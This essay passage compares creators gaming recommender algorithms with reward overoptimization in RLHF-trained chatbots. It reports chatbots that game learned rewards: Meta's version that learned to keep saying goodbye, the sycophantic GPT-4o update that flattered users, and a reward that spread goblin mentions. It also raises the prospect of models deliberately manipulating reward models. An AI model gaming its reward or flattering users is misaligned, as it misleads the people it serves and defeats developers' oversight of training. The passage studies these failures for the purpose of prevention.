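An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows why the curve can turn. A chatbot has three possible answers to a question. It gives a good one (worth 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time, and a bad one (0.4) 2% of the time. The reward is 60% of the answer's worth plus 0.4 points for sounding confident, which only the bad answer does. The rewards are therefore 0.54 for the good answer, 0.36 for the mediocre one and 0.64 for the bad one.

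| Weight on the KL penalty | Share of bad answers | Average reward | Average worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Light training mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones. Once few mediocre answers are left, the reward can rise further only if the bad answer becomes more common. Before training, reward and worth had a correlation of 0.82, so an analyst would have approved of the reward.

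Researchers have since found the same curve with other kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on scores from rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer should contain. On a set of health questions unlike the training questions, the true score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak.

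In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model's accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points during training. The model went from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on four. Its answers became longer, cited more sources and used more legal jargon.

Optimizing against a learned reward doesn't always make the true score rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so optimizing against it does no harm. The harm depends on which answers the model overrates relative to others. Under other conditions, the true score can improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover.

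Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply something that Gao and colleagues' formula lacked, which is how the possible gain depends on the amount of human feedback. They prove, for a simplified model, that

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is how much answers vary in quality, K is the KL divergence that engineers allow, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise the limit. More feedback does, but slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%.

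Their experiments used a much larger gold model than Gao and colleagues did, and the results fitted this slow growth well. For the smallest reward model, though, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well as the square root of a logarithm. They also chose among answers that an unchanged chatbot had already written, and the judge was again a model, so the law still needs testing on human judgements and on chatbots that training has changed.

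### Why rare, huge errors matter

El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that selecting on a measure is most dangerous when its errors have a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are only somewhat rarer than large ones.

Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are good (worth 1) and half are bad (worth 0). Each answer's score is its worth plus a random error, and we keep only the answers that score above some threshold. Normal errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Heavy-tailed errors are always at least 1 and exceed any larger number x with probability 1/x³. The table shows the share of kept answers that are good.

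| Threshold | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors | Heavy-tailed errors for bad answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 87% | 89% | 56% |
| 4 | 98% | 70% | 8% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 58% | Almost 0% |

To score above 10, a good answer needs an error above 9 and a bad one needs an error above 10. With normal errors, the first is almost 15,000 times as likely as the second. With heavy-tailed errors, it is only 1.4 times as likely, so a huge score is hardly any evidence that an answer is good.

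The last column drops the assumption that errors are unrelated to worth, and strict selection then leaves us worse off than choosing at random. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyses a case like this, in which large errors tend to accompany low values and pushing the measure up drives the goal to its minimum. Oddly, the goal falls faster in this example when the tail is thinner. How bad things get therefore depends on which items have the large errors, as well as on the tail. Creators who add bait belong in the last column, because bait raises the error and lowers the value.

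Recommenders can have this problem too. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated 100,000 versions of a recommender whose suggestions gradually changed what a user wanted. They ranked the versions by a measure that underestimated this effect but had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. The version that ranked first on the measure scored 986 on the true goal, while the highest score any version achieved on that goal was 56,539.

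*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty, which is meant to keep the chatbot close to the original, may not prevent such results if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed. For example, if one answer in a million scores a billion, it adds 1,000 to the average reward, although the chatbot behaves almost exactly as before. The reward can then grow without limit while the answers are no better than the original chatbot's.

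They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found light ones. This is reassuring only for those two models, and the reward can have a light tail even if its errors depend on quality. Capping the reward would remove the danger of a few extremely high scores, but a chatbot could still learn to prefer a bad answer with a slightly higher score, as in the three-answer example.

### Chatbots that learn from their users

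Most RLHF uses paid annotators. A chatbot trained on its own users' reactions is much closer to a recommender, and Meta has tested one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would put a heart on an answer, which happened about once in a thousand answers. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, varying only the weight on hearts alongside helpfulness and safety, and gave them to real users.

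| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart when they finish a conversation, and answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly while the user was still typing. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

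The problem was mostly a badly chosen goal rather than a prediction error, since the reward model correctly predicted that the new versions would get more hearts. Hearts had looked like an excellent target because users who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week later, and the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts that ten earlier versions received. But Meta hadn't trained any of those earlier versions to attract hearts.

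OpenAI ran into a similar problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. On 24 April 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

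The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that users sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly. The update also changed how the chatbot used newer data and its memory of past conversations, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

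The A/B tests didn't catch the problem, because the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to trust the users' reactions. It later said this was "the wrong call". Facebook had similar warnings from its user surveys in 2018.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. YouTube had made much the same change when it moved beyond watch time. OpenAI also promised to block future launches over problems like sycophancy, even when A/B tests look good. That promise is probably more useful, because long-term satisfaction is hard to measure before a launch.

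### Where creators and chatbots differ

**Goals and costs.** A creator stops adding bait when more of it would lose her more than it gains. In RLHF, the KL penalty also limits how far the chatbot goes for reward, but engineers choose the penalty's size, and it penalizes any change to the answers, good or bad. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping the training early. At the same distance from the original chatbot, answers were no better with the penalty than without it. Creators also care about things besides pay. The freelance writers in Serra-Garcia's study rarely made false statements, even when she paid them for clicks. A chatbot's honest habits come from its earlier training, and training on the reward can remove them.

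Creators compete for limited attention, but one chatbot facing one reward model has no rival to respond to. Results showing that competition between creators may have no equilibrium therefore don't carry over to ordinary RLHF. They might apply to companies whose chatbots compete for the same users, which El and Zou warn about in *Moloch's Bargain*. Vaid found that agents can also copy each other's tricks, but that requires several agents working side by side.

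Creators can take years to learn what works, while Han and colleagues' training took one or two days, with about 10,000 steps of 128 examples each. The reward model scores every answer immediately, and its score doesn't depend on luck or on what else is in the feed that day.

Platforms keep retraining their recommenders on new posts, but a reward model that stays fixed keeps the same weaknesses throughout training. Engineers can instead collect new comparisons of the AI's outputs and retrain the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) did this four times with small models and a simulated judge. Overoptimization shrank but didn't disappear, and the improvements faded after about three rounds.

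Keeping all the old comparisons and restarting the chatbot from its original version each round worked best. Chatbots that continued from an overoptimized version often failed to recover. A platform can't restart its creators, so their bad habits may be harder to remove. In these experiments the simulated judge was right by definition, so retraining could fix only prediction errors.

A company can't always restart cleanly either. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how a faulty reward for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality favoured answers that mentioned goblins and other creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but two thirds of goblin mentions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other personalities. OpenAI removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company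 found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Creators can also keep their habits after the rewards for them end.

Users on a recommender platform can skip a post, but an annotator who compares two chatbot answers has to pick one, even if both are bad. The chatbot's eventual users can leave, but their leaving affects training only if the company counts it.

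*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who can decide whether to start on something but not how long they then spend on it. Suppose a chatbot's rambling answers hold an engineer for ten minutes and its concise ones for four, and the algorithm maximizes her time. She has to refuse the rambling answers more than 60% of the time before the algorithm does better by giving concise ones. Each time she refuses, she goes without the help she would have got that day. This is worth it if she looks far enough ahead; otherwise, the algorithm ends up steering her. Shirali shows that a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, makes it much easier for users to get what they want.

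### Strong evidence or just an illustration?

One can argue that creators are strong evidence about AI training because their task is harder than the chatbot's. They have few attempts, noisy results and little idea of how the ranking works, and some have scruples. If they still find ways to raise the score without helping anyone, an optimizer with millions of scored attempts should find more. The evidence from platforms also comes from real people over many years, whereas Gao, Aouad, Wolf and their colleagues all used a model as the judge. The heart experiment and the GPT-4o update also went wrong in much the same way as Facebook's feed did.

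One reason to treat creators as only an illustration is that they find tricks differently from the way training does. Creators understand their audience, form theories about the algorithm and can invent a kind of post that nobody has made before. Training mostly reinforces what the chatbot already sometimes writes, so it may never find a trick that requires a long plan, even if it optimizes faster than a creator does. The evidence about creators is also weaker than it looks, since much of it comes from leaked memos and unnamed political parties. Researchers can run controlled experiments on chatbots directly, which makes the analogy less useful.

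Much of this disagreement may depend on how inventive the chatbot is. Gao and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their scaling laws might not hold for models that were. A chatbot that can work out how it is being scored and act on that is more like a creator who studies X's code than like the models in their experiments. The comparison with creators should therefore become more informative as models improve.

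For now, creators are poor evidence about how *much* a chatbot will change. The few percent of extra posts in the attention experiments, for example, have no counterpart in RLHF. But four claims about creators don't depend on their having goals, rivals or months to adapt, and experiments or incidents involving chatbots support each of them:

- **A high correlation measured before optimization doesn't show that a proxy is safe to optimize.** Meta's reward model had a correlation of 0.95 with hearts, and training on it still produced a chatbot that wouldn't stop saying goodbye.
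- **Better prediction can't fix a badly chosen goal.** A perfect model of thumbs-up ratings would reward flattery whenever users do.
- **A test that relies on the rewarded signal can miss gaming.** Users' approval was part of both the training and the testing of the GPT-4o update, and the clearest warning came from testers who judged the answers themselves.
- **Retraining on adapted output helps but may not finish the job.** It corrected many of the reward model's errors in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, but some overoptimization remained after four rounds.

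In Immorlica and colleagues' model, tricks and quality rise together because users would refuse a post that added tricks without adding quality. This result doesn't carry over to chatbots trained on an ordinary reward model. That training has no equivalent of users' refusal, so a chatbot can learn more tricks without the same pressure to become more useful.
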